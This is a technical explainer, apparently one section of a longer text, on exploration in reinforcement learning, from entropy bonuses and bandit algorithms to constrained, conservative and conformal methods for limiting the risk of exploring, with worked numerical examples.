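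Real tasks contain traps of this kind when success takes a series of precise actions and failure leaves the agent free to do anything. Zhang and colleagues simulated a car following a path at high speed, a drone with four separately controlled rotors, and a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO on all three. At one point, the car was about to leave its path, and soft actor-critic steered it further away, while PPO braked and turned back. Soft actor-critic learned quickly with a simplified model of the drone but failed with the realistic one.

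The two algorithms differ in more than the entropy bonus, so this comparison alone does not establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore modified soft actor-critic to keep a second set of value estimates without entropy, and to use these wherever the two sets disagree strongly. The drone's average score improved from −475 to −248, where zero is ideal. The car's improved from −2,004 to −1,250, but this gain is less certain because the car's scores varied widely. Automatic tuning of α, as in step 4 above, improved the car's score to −1,552 but worsened the drone's to −667. A single α for all states cannot make the agent precise at the critical moments and varied elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues present their version as a test of the explanation, since comparing the two sets of estimates becomes impractical with many kinds of action.

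They also argue that entropy can help where precision matters less. In one task, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. PPO learned to move towards the goal, halted in front of the wall and gradually stopped trying anything else, while soft actor-critic found the way around. Soft actor-critic also did better at balancing a two-part arm upright and at making a one-legged robot hop, which it learned by leaning forward in a way that looked bad at the time. In these tasks, overvaluing an action led the agent out of a dead end. Haarnoja and colleagues' walking robot shows that entropy does not always mislead the agent in four-legged walking either. Whether entropy helps depends on the robot, the reward and how much error the task allows.

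### The stairwell as one more place to visit

A policy with the highest possible entropy in every state chooses all actions with equal probability, which is random search. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) lists entropy bonuses alongside epsilon-greedy and action noise as simple exploration strategies. A robot that starts with equal value estimates for all doors at the ten junctions picks a door at random at each one, just as the random robot does.

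Its behaviour changes as it learns where the doors lead, even if it never receives a reward, because a longer attempt contains more choices and so brings more entropy bonuses. An attempt can end at any of the ten wrong doors or at the goal. If the robot knows the layout and maximises its total entropy without discounting, it makes all eleven endings equally likely. It then reaches the goal on one attempt in 11, compared with one in 1,024 for the coin-tossing robot, but it also falls down the stairs on one attempt in 11, compared with one in 128.

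State entropy has the same flaw. Hazan and colleagues' method gives the highest reward to the bottom of the stairwell because the robot has never been there. Once the robot falls, it stays there, and too much time in one place lowers the entropy, so the method does favor falling less often. But it never favors avoiding the stairs altogether, because the value of a first visit, −log d(s), grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero. In any state the robot has not yet visited often, the version of the method with guarantees for unknown environments takes the action it has tried least, so it would open the door to the stairs by its second visit to junction 7.

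A designer can add a penalty for falling, but a Boltzmann policy still gives every action some probability. If α is 1 and the soft value of the door to the stairs is 5 lower than that of the other door, the robot takes the door to the stairs about once in 150 visits. Robustness to obstacles does not remove the problem, because the entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not it includes a disaster. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any α above zero, the bonus can lower the average return over the worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the environment.

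How evenly an agent covers states is also a poor guide to what it will learn. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct an environment with three states and one unknown fact about how it works. One action at the start reveals the fact. Every policy that maximises state entropy skips that action, goes to a random state and stays there, because the entropy is calculated over many runs, which together cover the states evenly. No single run teaches the agent anything about the fact. In another example, they reward an agent for varied actions and varied next states together, and the policy that maximises this reward runs the revealing test only one time in three. These are small examples built to expose the gap between coverage and learning, and they do not show how often it matters in practice.

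### Entropy under a safety constraint

One response is to maximise entropy only among policies that are safe enough. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a version of soft actor-critic with one critic for reward and another for cost, a separate measure of harm. The weight on cost adapts during training, as the entropy weight α does, to balance safety against reward and exploration.

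For state entropy the mathematics is harder, because the entropy of a whole distribution of visits is not a sum of separate rewards for each step. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximise the entropy of visits to states and actions while keeping the expected cost below a limit. Their program minimises

−entropy + β · (excess cost)²

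where the excess is zero for any policy within the limit and β sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best achievable entropy, and exceeds the limit by no more than ε on average. The bound on the number of episodes grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes 64 times as many. Wolf and colleagues expect the real cost to be lower, and describe earlier attempts, including one by Yang and Spaan, as heuristics without such a guarantee.

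Wolf and colleagues tested the method on a cart that must swing a pole upright without rolling too far to either side. Late in training, 94 percent of the saved policies kept within 0.01 of the limit, compared with 53 percent for an earlier method that tended to swing back and forth across it. The new method also kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for the earlier one. In another task, the limit restricted how far the agent could depart from an existing policy that always headed for the centre of an area. The agent covered the area more evenly as they loosened this limit.

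The guarantee concerns the policy at the end of training. The penalty is zero until the estimated harm exceeds the limit, so the program corrects a harmful policy only after running it. This is not a problem in a simulator, but the robot at junction 7 would have to fall before the limit took effect. Even under the final policy, the robot may sometimes fall, because the limit applies to average harm.

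*Guardian* (2025) uses a hard limit instead. An external rule marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden, and the agent maximises reward and policy entropy over the permitted actions alone. If the rule forbids going through the door to the stairs, the robot can choose randomly among its other actions without falling down them. Safety then depends entirely on the rule, so someone has to know which actions to forbid.

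*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) advises against maximising policy entropy when several agents work together under strict safety requirements, because it makes their actions more random. It proposes rewarding the agents for varied observations instead. This removes some of the random actions, but an agent can still get a new observation by doing something unsafe, such as falling down a stairwell.

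## Choosing the trial that teaches most

Directed exploration requires an agent to estimate each action's value and to keep track of how far wrong each estimate could be.

### The best value the data allow

One way to use that knowledge is optimism under uncertainty. The agent assumes that every action is as good as the data so far allow, and takes the one that comes out best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the best-known version, UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1. After trying each action once, the agent computes a score for every action a:

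score(a) = average reward of a + √(2 ln t / n(a))

Here t is the current round and n(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a. The square root, called the confidence radius, measures how far the average could plausibly be from the true value. The score is an upper confidence bound, the top of the range of plausible values. An action can score highly because it has given high rewards or because the agent has rarely tried it.

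With UCB1, the unlucky player at the two slot machines, who sees the left one pay and the better right one fail, does go back to the right one, as one possible run of results shows:

| Round | Left machine's record | Right machine's record | Left score | Right score | Choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2.48 | 1.48 | left, fails |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1.68 | 1.67 | left, pays |
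| 5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1.70 | 1.79 | right, pays |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1.76 | 1.84 | right |

In round 5 the player goes back to the right machine, which has never paid, because one failure is weak evidence. Even if the left machine had paid every time, the player would have tried the right one again in round 7.

The proof that UCB1 works assumes that every true average lies within one radius of the observed one. The best machine's score is then at least its true average μ*, and since the player picks the machine with the highest score, that machine's score is also at least μ*. Its true average is at most two radii below its score, so the player can pick a machine that is worse than the best by Δ only while Δ ≤ 2√(2 ln t / n), which means n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ². If Δ is 0.1, the player picks the worse machine at most about 7,400 times in the first 10,000 plays and about 11,000 times in the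 first million. A player who keeps ε at 0.1 picks it 50,000 times in a million plays.

Regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. The constant multiplying the logarithm is large when two machines are nearly equal, but for K machines and T plays, regret never grows faster than √(KT ln T). No algorithm can improve on √(KT) in the worst case.

### Drawing from beliefs

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. The agent describes its beliefs about each machine's payout rate by a probability distribution. It starts from a prior, its belief before any data, and updates it after every play. In each round it draws one plausible rate for each machine and plays the machine with the highest draw. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, then after s payouts and f failures the belief in a rate θ is proportional to

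θˢ (1 − θ)ᶠ

In the unlucky start above, with one payout on the left and one failure on the right, the right machine has the higher draw with probability 1/6. Another try on the left machine raises that probability to 30 percent if it fails and lowers it to 10 percent if it pays. These are also the probabilities, given the data, that the right machine is the better one. Thompson sampling plays each action with the same probability that the agent assigns to that action being the best.

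Thompson sampling's randomness is quite different from that of epsilon-greedy. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the first action 82 percent of the time, the third 18 percent and the second almost never. Epsilon-greedy gives the second and third equal shares of its random trials, even though 1,000 trials have already shown that the second is worse than the first.

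William Thompson proposed the method for clinical trials in 1933, but researchers largely ignored it for most of the next eight decades. Companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it. It also applies well beyond slot machines. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter with 184,756 possible routes to work, who learns the travel time of each road she drives along. Every morning she draws a plausible time for each road and takes the route that would be quickest if those times were correct. Her trips soon took little longer than the best possible ones. Epsilon-greedy learned far more slowly, because its exploratory trips followed random routes.

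### Paying for information

Neither method asks what a trial would teach. Information gain measures this directly, as the amount by which the agent expects a trial to reduce the entropy of its beliefs. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, apply it to beliefs about which action is best, and weigh it against cost. In each round, their agent picks its probabilities for the actions so as to minimise

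(expected regret)² / (information gain)

Suppose one machine is known to pay one coin half the time. A second pays one coin either 75 percent or 25 percent of the time, and the agent gives the higher rate a 25 percent chance of being correct. Playing the known machine provides no information and has an expected regret of 0.0625 coins, because there is a 25 percent chance that the other machine pays 0.25 coins more on average. Playing the unknown machine has an expected regret of 0.1875 coins. The ratio of squared expected regret to information gained is lowest if the agent plays the unknown machine half the time. If that machine pays, the chance that it has the higher rate rises to 50 percent, and the agent then plays it every time. If it doesn't pay, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the agent then plays it one time in eight.

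The knowledge gradient method values a trial only by how much it would improve the next decision, so here it never tries the unknown machine. A single payout from that machine would only make it look as good as the other, so no single trial could make the agent prefer it. Two payouts in a row would change the decision, and information gain assigns value to the first one.

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling have a different weakness. They try only actions that might turn out to be best. Suppose one of 1,024 machines always pays and the rest never do, and the player may split each coin among several machines. A split coin can never earn the full reward, so both methods stake whole coins and may need more than a thousand plays. Russo and Van Roy's method splits the first coin over half the machines to learn which half contains the winner. Repeating this on the remaining machines finds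 the winner in ten plays. The first coin has the same expected payout whether it is split or staked whole.

What the agent tries to learn also matters. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that does best by showing a customer every product, since she then picks her favourite. A program that also tries to learn her full ranking will hide her favourite to find out what she likes second best, then hide that too. Each trial reveals more of her ranking but doesn't help the program choose what to show her.

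In large problems, engineers often estimate what a trial would teach from disagreement between learned models. They train several neural networks to predict the result of an action, and reward the agent for actions where the predictions differ:

bonus(s, a) = variance of f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), …, f_N(s, a)

If five networks predict that a push will move a block by 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 centimetres, the variance is 0.004 and the agent has little to learn by pushing. If they predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, the variance is 2.

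### Designed experiments and dual control

Statisticians chose experiments this way before anyone built learning agents. Russo and Van Roy trace the use of information gain to Dennis Lindley, whose work in the 1950s helped found Bayesian experimental design. The usual aim in that field is to learn as much as possible from a fixed number of trials, regardless of the reward from each trial.

Control engineers had the harder problem of experimenting on a machine while also running it, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called dual control in 1960. A driver in an unfamiliar truck has to stay on the road, but tapping the brakes now shows how they respond, which makes the next bend safer. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that Feldbaum's controller needs both probing, to identify the system better, and caution, to keep it stable. An ordinary adaptive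 controller learns only from past observations, but *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that a dual controller also accounts for what it will observe later. It can therefore choose an action with a worse immediate result because of what that action will reveal.

In principle, the designer can find the best such policy by treating the controller's beliefs as part of the state. The robot's state is then its position together with its beliefs about its motors, and a probe is an action that moves it to a better-informed state. Exact solutions are rare because the number of possible beliefs is enormous. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) derives an exact solution for a class of linear systems under the worst possible disturbances.

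Probing can lower the total control cost even when the solution is approximate. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compares three controllers in a small simulation. One did not explore, one added random noise to its commands, and one probed the parameters that mattered for later control. Targeted probing had the lowest total cost. The random noise also gave the controller some information, but not enough to offset the control cost it added.

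### Practice runs in mice

Mice also explore purposefully. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (Shamash, Lee and colleagues, 2023), mice explored a round platform with a shelter and an obstacle for 20 minutes. Between slow bouts of investigation, they made a few quick runs straight to the obstacle's edge. The researchers then removed the obstacle and played a threatening sound. In 42 percent of escapes, the mice first ran to where the edge had been, which shows that they had memorised that spot as a point on the way to the shelter.

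In a second group, whenever a mouse set off for the edge, a laser activated part of its motor cortex and made it stop and turn. These mice covered as much ground as the others and spent as much time around the obstacle, but they headed for the edge in only 13 percent of their escapes. The figure was between 55 and 65 percent when the researchers used the laser to block other movements, or allowed two runs to the edge before blocking the rest. So the laser itself did not prevent learning, and one or two practice runs seem to have been enough for the mice to learn.

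Shamash and colleagues also simulated the task. One standard learning algorithm needed 45,000 steps of random exploration to learn an escape route, and 30,000 when the researchers added practice runs. For another algorithm, adding practice runs reduced the number from 125,000 to 20,000. Tiago Branco, who led the study, suggests in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Structured exploration allows biological brains to learn faster than AI* (2023) that animals need less experience partly because their exploration "is not random and instead focuses on salient objects".

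Each group had only eight mice, though the controls make the main result fairly convincing. The result doesn't show that mice calculate what a run will teach them, because an instinct to run at the edges of things would produce the same behaviour. The simulations don't show it either, because the researchers wrote the useful runs into the program.

### The noisy screen

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching random noise. A designer might choose this reward on the theory that errors show where the agent has something to learn. But if the agent finds a television showing static, its predictions will always be wrong and the reward will never stop. A fair coin has the same effect. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the agent has seen.

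The usual reply is to count only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. The rest, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness in the world itself. Before an agent first tosses a coin, it may have both kinds, since it does not know whether the coin is fair. After a thousand tosses it knows the odds well, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

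Separating the two is harder than defining them. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) trains a network to predict both the result and the noise, then subtracts the predicted noise from the error. For the fair coin, this leaves 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Disagreement between models about a noisy screen also fades eventually, because all the networks learn to predict the same average picture, but this can take a lot of data.

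Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward progress instead:

bonus = expected error before the last update − error now

The method takes the logarithm of both errors and uses a second network to estimate the first error. The agent earns no reward from static on average, because it predicts static no better after an update than before.

Hou and colleagues compared the methods using a simulated car in a valley, counting how many of 100 regions of positions and speeds each agent reached. They then added a control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. An earlier attempt to filter out noise rewarded the agent for errors in predicting only what it could influence. With that reward, the agent reached 91 percent of regions without the noise and 13 percent with it. Coverage fell from 91 to 61 percent when the reward was disagreement between models, and from 77 to 67 percent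 when it was learning progress. With the method that subtracts predicted noise, the agent reached only 33 percent of regions without the noise and 13 percent with it.

Learning progress was the least affected by noise, but without noise it explored less than disagreement did. Its six-point lead under noise is uncertain because each method had only five runs and scores varied widely. Hou and colleagues still regard robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

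### The price of knowing what one does not know

All these methods depend on calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the agent's estimated errors must match its actual errors. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) proves one theorem that covers most optimistic methods, whose main condition is a valid confidence radius. If an engineer cuts the bonus in UCB1 to a tenth of its size, the unlucky player may play more than 250,000 times before he tries the right machine a second time. If the radius is too wide, he keeps testing machines that he could safely have given up.

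Thompson sampling's weakness is that it depends on a good prior. Russo and colleagues simulated choosing among three advertisements with average click rates of about 2, 1 and 0.5 percent. A prior that treated every click rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely led to more regret than one based on realistic rates, because the agent first had to learn that all three rates were low.

The other drawback is the computation required. UCB1 and Thompson sampling need almost none for a handful of slot machines. With a large neural network, nobody can compute exact beliefs about millions of parameters, so engineers approximate them. An ensemble of five networks takes roughly five times the computation of one. Hou and colleagues note that methods based on fuller probability models are hard to scale to images. Information-directed sampling also requires solving an optimisation problem in every round,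 which can take a lot of computation when there are many actions.

### The directed robot on the stairs

These drawbacks hardly arise at the ten junctions, since there are only twenty doors and each always does the same thing. Suppose the robot repeats any door it knows leads onward, and otherwise tries one it has not opened. Its first choice at junction 7 is a guess, so it falls down the stairwell with probability 1/2, compared with 8/9 for the random robot. If it survives, it guesses wrong at half of the other nine junctions on average, so it reaches the goal after an average of 4.5 failed attempts, or 5.5 attempts in total.

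A robot that explores more eagerly does worse. Suppose an optimistic robot treats every untried door as if it led to the reward. It opens the first such door it comes to, and stops exploring once it has reached the goal, since no route can earn more. If it guesses right at junction 7 but wrong at junction 9, it has to start again, and when it next gets to junction 7, it opens the door it hasn't tried there. The robot survives only if its first choices at junctions 7, 8, 9 and 10 are all right, which has a probability of 1/16. It falls 15 times out of 16, more often than the random robot, and always within ten attempts.

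The optimist wrongly treats the two doors at a junction as unrelated. A robot programmed with the fact that exactly one of them leads on can gain no information from the second door once it has found the right one, so if it chose by information gain, it would leave that door shut. But it would still fall half the time, because the first door it opens at junction 7 gives it as much information as the first door at any other junction, and the formula for information gain doesn't account for the danger of the stairs. Better targeting cannot reduce the risk below one half for any robot that goes on to the goal, because the doors look alike and the robot has to open one of them.

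Russo and colleagues add caution to Thompson sampling as a separate restriction. Before each choice, the agent discards every action whose expected reward, given current evidence, is below a set level, then samples as usual from the rest. It can readmit a discarded action later if trials of similar actions raise its expected reward.

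## Setting a limit on the risk of exploring

Designers can limit harm directly by setting a risk budget, the amount or probability of harm they will allow, instead of ruling out actions with a low expected reward. They have to decide whether the budget limits average or worst-case harm, and whether it covers one episode or everything the agent ever does.

### What a limit can promise

The most common limit applies to the average. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives two scores at each step, a reward r and a cost c that measures harm. A collision might cost 1 and everything else 0. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as finding the policy π that maximises

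J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

while keeping

J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here J is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the budget. Because reward and cost are totaled separately, no amount of reward can make up for an expected total cost above d.

An expected total does not show how the harm is spread across episodes. If the limit is an expected 1 unit of harm per episode, a policy that causes exactly 1 unit every time meets it, and so does a policy that causes none in 99 episodes and 100 units in the next. A designer who cares about the difference can limit the probability of harm instead, for example by allowing at most a 1 percent chance of entering an unsafe state during an episode.

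When even one violation is unacceptable, the limit has to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of the distance between cars and the force of a robot's motors, which can ruin the hardware if it goes too high even once. An agent that is still learning can rarely be certain of staying within such a limit, so the usual guarantee is that, with high probability, it will never violate the limit.

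*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and shows how some of them are related. For instance, the probability of at least one accident is never more than the sum of the probabilities at each step. A designer who wants at most a 1 percent risk over 100 steps can therefore allow 0.01 percent at each step. This limit is cautious because the sum counts an episode with two accidents twice.

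A limit can also apply to reward. For example, a company may let a program experiment as long as total revenue never falls below 90 percent of what the current method would have earned.

The period that a risk limit covers matters as much as its size. Suppose the designer allows the robot at the ten junctions at most a 1 percent chance of falling down the stairs across all its attempts. If it picks doors at random, each attempt carries a risk of 1 in 128, or 0.78 percent. Two attempts carry 1.56 percent, so the limit allows only one, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the goal. If the designer instead applies the 1 percent limit to each attempt separately, the robot can make any number of attempts without exceeding it. The robot is then as likely to fall before it reaches the goal as one with no limit.

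A robot can achieve more within the same risk limit if it knows where the danger is. Suppose the designer tells the robot that only junction 7 is dangerous. The robot can then learn the first six doors without risk, but the first door it opens at junction 7 carries a 50 percent risk. It can stay within a 1 percent limit by opening a door there with a probability of 1 in 50. This gives it a 1 percent chance of falling and a 1 percent chance of reaching the goal, which is about ten times the random robot's chance of reaching it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to be random in this way, because a mixture of actions can meet the limit exactly. A designer who would never accept a 50 percent risk of losing the robot may not want a policy that occasionally takes that risk.

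### Safe in the end or safe throughout

Many methods meet their risk limit only after training ends. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reserves the term "safe exploration" for methods in which every policy the agent uses during training is also safe.

Lagrangian methods, the standard approach to constrained problems, turn the cost into a penalty. The agent maximises r − λc, where λ is the price of one unit of cost, and the program adjusts the price after each round of training:

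λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight λ changes. If the cost limit is 1, the current policy's cost is 5 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4. If λ starts at zero, it rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, saw the same problem later in training. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but limited how far it could stray from a narrower zone. A Lagrangian method roughly kept to the limit until the robot learned to run, after about 350 rounds of training. Violations then grew faster than the penalty weight λ could adjust. With simpler robots, starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations but lost much of the reward. A fixed λ was no easier to choose. At 1, the four-legged robot far exceeded the limit, and at 5 it never learned to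 earn any reward.

Their own method, constrained policy optimisation, takes small steps. It uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of similar policies, and moves to the best one whose predicted cost is within the budget. Because the prediction can be wrong, the guarantee allows for an overshoot:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how much the policy may change in one step, and ε is the largest change in expected cost from the new policy's choice in any single state. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to 1,400 times ε, which is 14 even if ε is only 0.01.

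In the experiments, the costs stayed close to the limit, and on the two simplest tasks they matched it almost exactly. But the practical version relies on further approximations and includes a recovery step for policies that exceed the limit. It therefore falls between methods that are safe only at the end of training and those that are safe throughout. Wachi and colleagues do not credit it with a safety guarantee.

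In their survey, such guarantees are rare for limits on expected total cost. Of the 17 works it lists on this problem in which the agent learns by acting, one guarantees safety during training, five guarantee it after training, and eleven guarantee it at neither stage. For fixed limits that must hold at every step, seven of the eight works listed guarantee safety during training.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some guarantees cover only the average over a whole training run. If the first hundred policies exceed the budget by 5 and the next hundred stay 5 below it, the average violation is zero, but the later caution does not help the people harmed by the first hundred.

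An agent can keep its expected cost within a budget throughout training by tracking the cost it incurs. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) have the agent add the cost so far in an episode to a pessimistic forecast of what a cautious fallback policy would cost from that point on, and switch to the fallback before the sum reaches the budget. They prove that, with high probability, this keeps every training episode within the budget, provided that the fallback is safe and the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound.

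### Nine safe rounds for one trial

The promise to keep a share of a baseline's reward leads to simple bookkeeping. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but cannot afford to be more than 10 percent below its usual revenue at any time. If the current page earns μ₀ per round on average and the permitted loss is a share α, the budget after t rounds is

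Z(t) = μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) − (1 − α) · t · μ₀

where μ(1) is the average reward of the page shown in round 1, and so on. The company keeps its promise as long as Z never falls below zero.

Suppose the current page earns 0.5 per round and the company promises to keep 90 percent of that, or 0.45. Each round with the current page adds 0.05 to the budget. A new page might earn nothing, so trying it could use up 0.45, which takes nine rounds with the current page to build up. If the new page earns nothing, the company has 4.5 after ten rounds, exactly 90 percent of the 5 it would have earned by keeping the current page throughout.

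Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, applies this check to the optimistic method from the previous section:

1. It finds the page with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. It works out what the budget would be after showing that page, crediting each new page with the lowest average that the data make plausible.
3. If the result is zero or more, it shows the page. Otherwise it shows the current page and saves up.

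Each trial uses less of the budget as evidence comes in. If the data show that a new page earns at least 0.3, another trial uses at most 0.15, which three safe rounds can replace. The algorithm also applies this lower bound to past trials, so after 20 trials of that page, the budget is 6 higher than if each were counted as earning nothing. Once the lower bound passes 0.45, further trials of the page no longer reduce the budget.

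A cruder method would show only the current page until the savings could cover any loss an ordinary bandit algorithm might make. Its worst-case regret is about 1/(αμ₀) times that of the ordinary algorithm, or 20 times in this example. Conservative UCB instead adds to the ordinary algorithm's regret a term proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of new pages. This term grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it matters less over time. Wu and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. In simulations with one better page and three worse ones, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

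The timing of the checks also matters. In the simulations in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), ordinary UCB fell below the guaranteed performance at times. A variant that had to meet the guarantee only at certain checkpoints fell below it between them, while the versions that checked every round always met it.

The promise is harder to keep when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline may not refill the budget at once. For example, a delivery robot that has gone exploring earns nothing on its way back. After an irreversible error, the budget never refills. If a robot with the same figures builds up a budget of 45 over 900 rounds and is then destroyed, it loses 0.45 in every later round, and the promise fails after 100 more. Such a limit suits revenue better than safety,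 and even for revenue it covers only expected earnings, so bad luck can still push actual earnings below 90 percent.

### Trials in stages

Doctors and software engineers limit risk by starting small. In a common design for the first trials of a cancer drug, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next three receive a higher one. If exactly one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a serious reaction. If two or more patients react seriously to a dose, the researchers stop raising it. At most six patients receive each dose before the researchers decide whether to go higher. If half of all patients would react seriously to a dose, the trial has a 17 percent chance of going beyond it, compared with 91 percent if one in ten would.

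Software companies often release a new version to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone, and go back to the old version if errors increase. Wu and colleagues describe a similar practice in which a company tests a new page on a small share of its visitors. As with the nine-to-one rule, a company that shows the new page to 10 percent of visitors keeps 90 percent of its revenue even if the page earns nothing.

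A staged rollout works only if problems show up in the early stages. If the first stage covers 1 percent of a million users, or 10,000 people, a fault that affects one user in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in that stage. A small first stage limits how many people a failure can harm, but not how badly it harms each one.

### Capping the departure from a safe policy

Staged trials do not specify how large the first step should be. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) introduces a method that calculates it from data. The user starts with a safe policy and a new policy that could earn more reward but has unknown risks, then states how much risk is acceptable. The method blends the two policies so that the agent behaves as much like the new one as the evidence allows.

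Prinster and colleagues make the choice of blend part of the statistical procedure. This avoids the bias that comes from simply estimating the risk of many blends and picking the boldest one that looks safe. Some of the risk estimates will be too low by chance, and picking this way favours the blends with those estimates.

They cap how much more likely the new policy may make any action. If π₀ is the safe policy and π₁ the new one, the probability of action a in situation x is proportional to

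min( π₁(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) )

and the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The following example has three actions and a cap β of 5:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | New ÷ safe | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 20% |
| B | 18% | 30% | 1.67 | 60% |
| C | 2% | 60% | 30 | 20% |

The cap cuts the probability of action C from 60 to 10 percent, and rescaling then raises it to 20 percent. A cap of 0.125 would reproduce the safe policy, and a cap of 30 or more would give the new policy. Suppose action A never causes harm, B causes harm 5 percent of the time, and C 30 percent of the time. The risk of harm is then 1.5 percent under the safe policy, 9 percent under the capped policy, and 19.5 percent under the new policy.

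The agent does not know these rates of harm, but it knows how likely each policy is to take each action, so it can use records from the safe policy to estimate harm under the capped one. Action C is ten times as likely under the capped policy as under the safe one, so each record of C counts ten times. Action A is a quarter as likely, so each record of A counts as a quarter of a record.

To choose β, the program starts with the smallest value and works upwards. For each value it computes

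w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_nℓ_n + w_max · B

where ℓ₁ is the harm in the first record and w₁ its weight. The last term stands for the next action, whose result is still unknown. The program assumes that it will cause the greatest possible harm, B, and gives it the largest weight that any action could have. All the weights together add up to 1. The program stops when the total exceeds the user's limit α, and uses the last β that passed.

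With 1,000 records in the proportions above, the weighted records contain 90 units of harm out of 1,000. The imaginary next action adds 10 to both numbers, giving 100 out of 1,010, or 9.9 percent, so a limit of 10 percent allows a cap of 5. With only 100 records in the same proportions, the result would be 19 out of 110, or 17 percent. The program would then have to choose a lower cap, so the agent stays closer to the safe policy when there is less data.

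To act, the agent uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β · π₀(a|x) / π₁(a|x) )

If the agent rejects the action, it draws again without carrying out the rejected action. In the example, it always accepts A and B but accepts C only one time in six, so it needs two draws per action on average. The agent doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all possible actions, which would be impossible for long sequences of text or for proteins. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy with a matching acceptance rule is faster. The user can change the risk limit later without retraining either policy.

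### What the guarantee covers

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. If α is 0.2, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The proof needs no assumptions about how harm depends on the action, or about how anyone trained the new policy.

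The method assumes that the safe policy meets the limit, that harm cannot exceed B, and that the situations the agent faces do not change in character. The safe policy must also give some probability to every action the new one might take. A robot that never opens a door at junction 7 has no records of what happens when it does, so the method cannot help it go further. The proof also uses exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the working version approximates them.

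The guarantee applies to the average risk across situations and possible sets of records. If a medical program has an average risk of 5 percent, the risk could be 1 percent for nine patients in ten and 41 percent for the tenth. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is less informative about individual decisions.

### Experiments on answers, data and sequences

The first experiment tested the calibration procedure on medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model. The data set covers about 4,850 questions. Language models had split each answer into claims and compared these with a reference answer. The program kept only claims whose confidence was above a threshold, and harm was the share of kept claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share. For example, if an answer has three true claims and one false one, and a higher threshold removes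 two of the true ones, the false share rises from 25 to 50 percent. Earlier conformal methods could not handle this directly.

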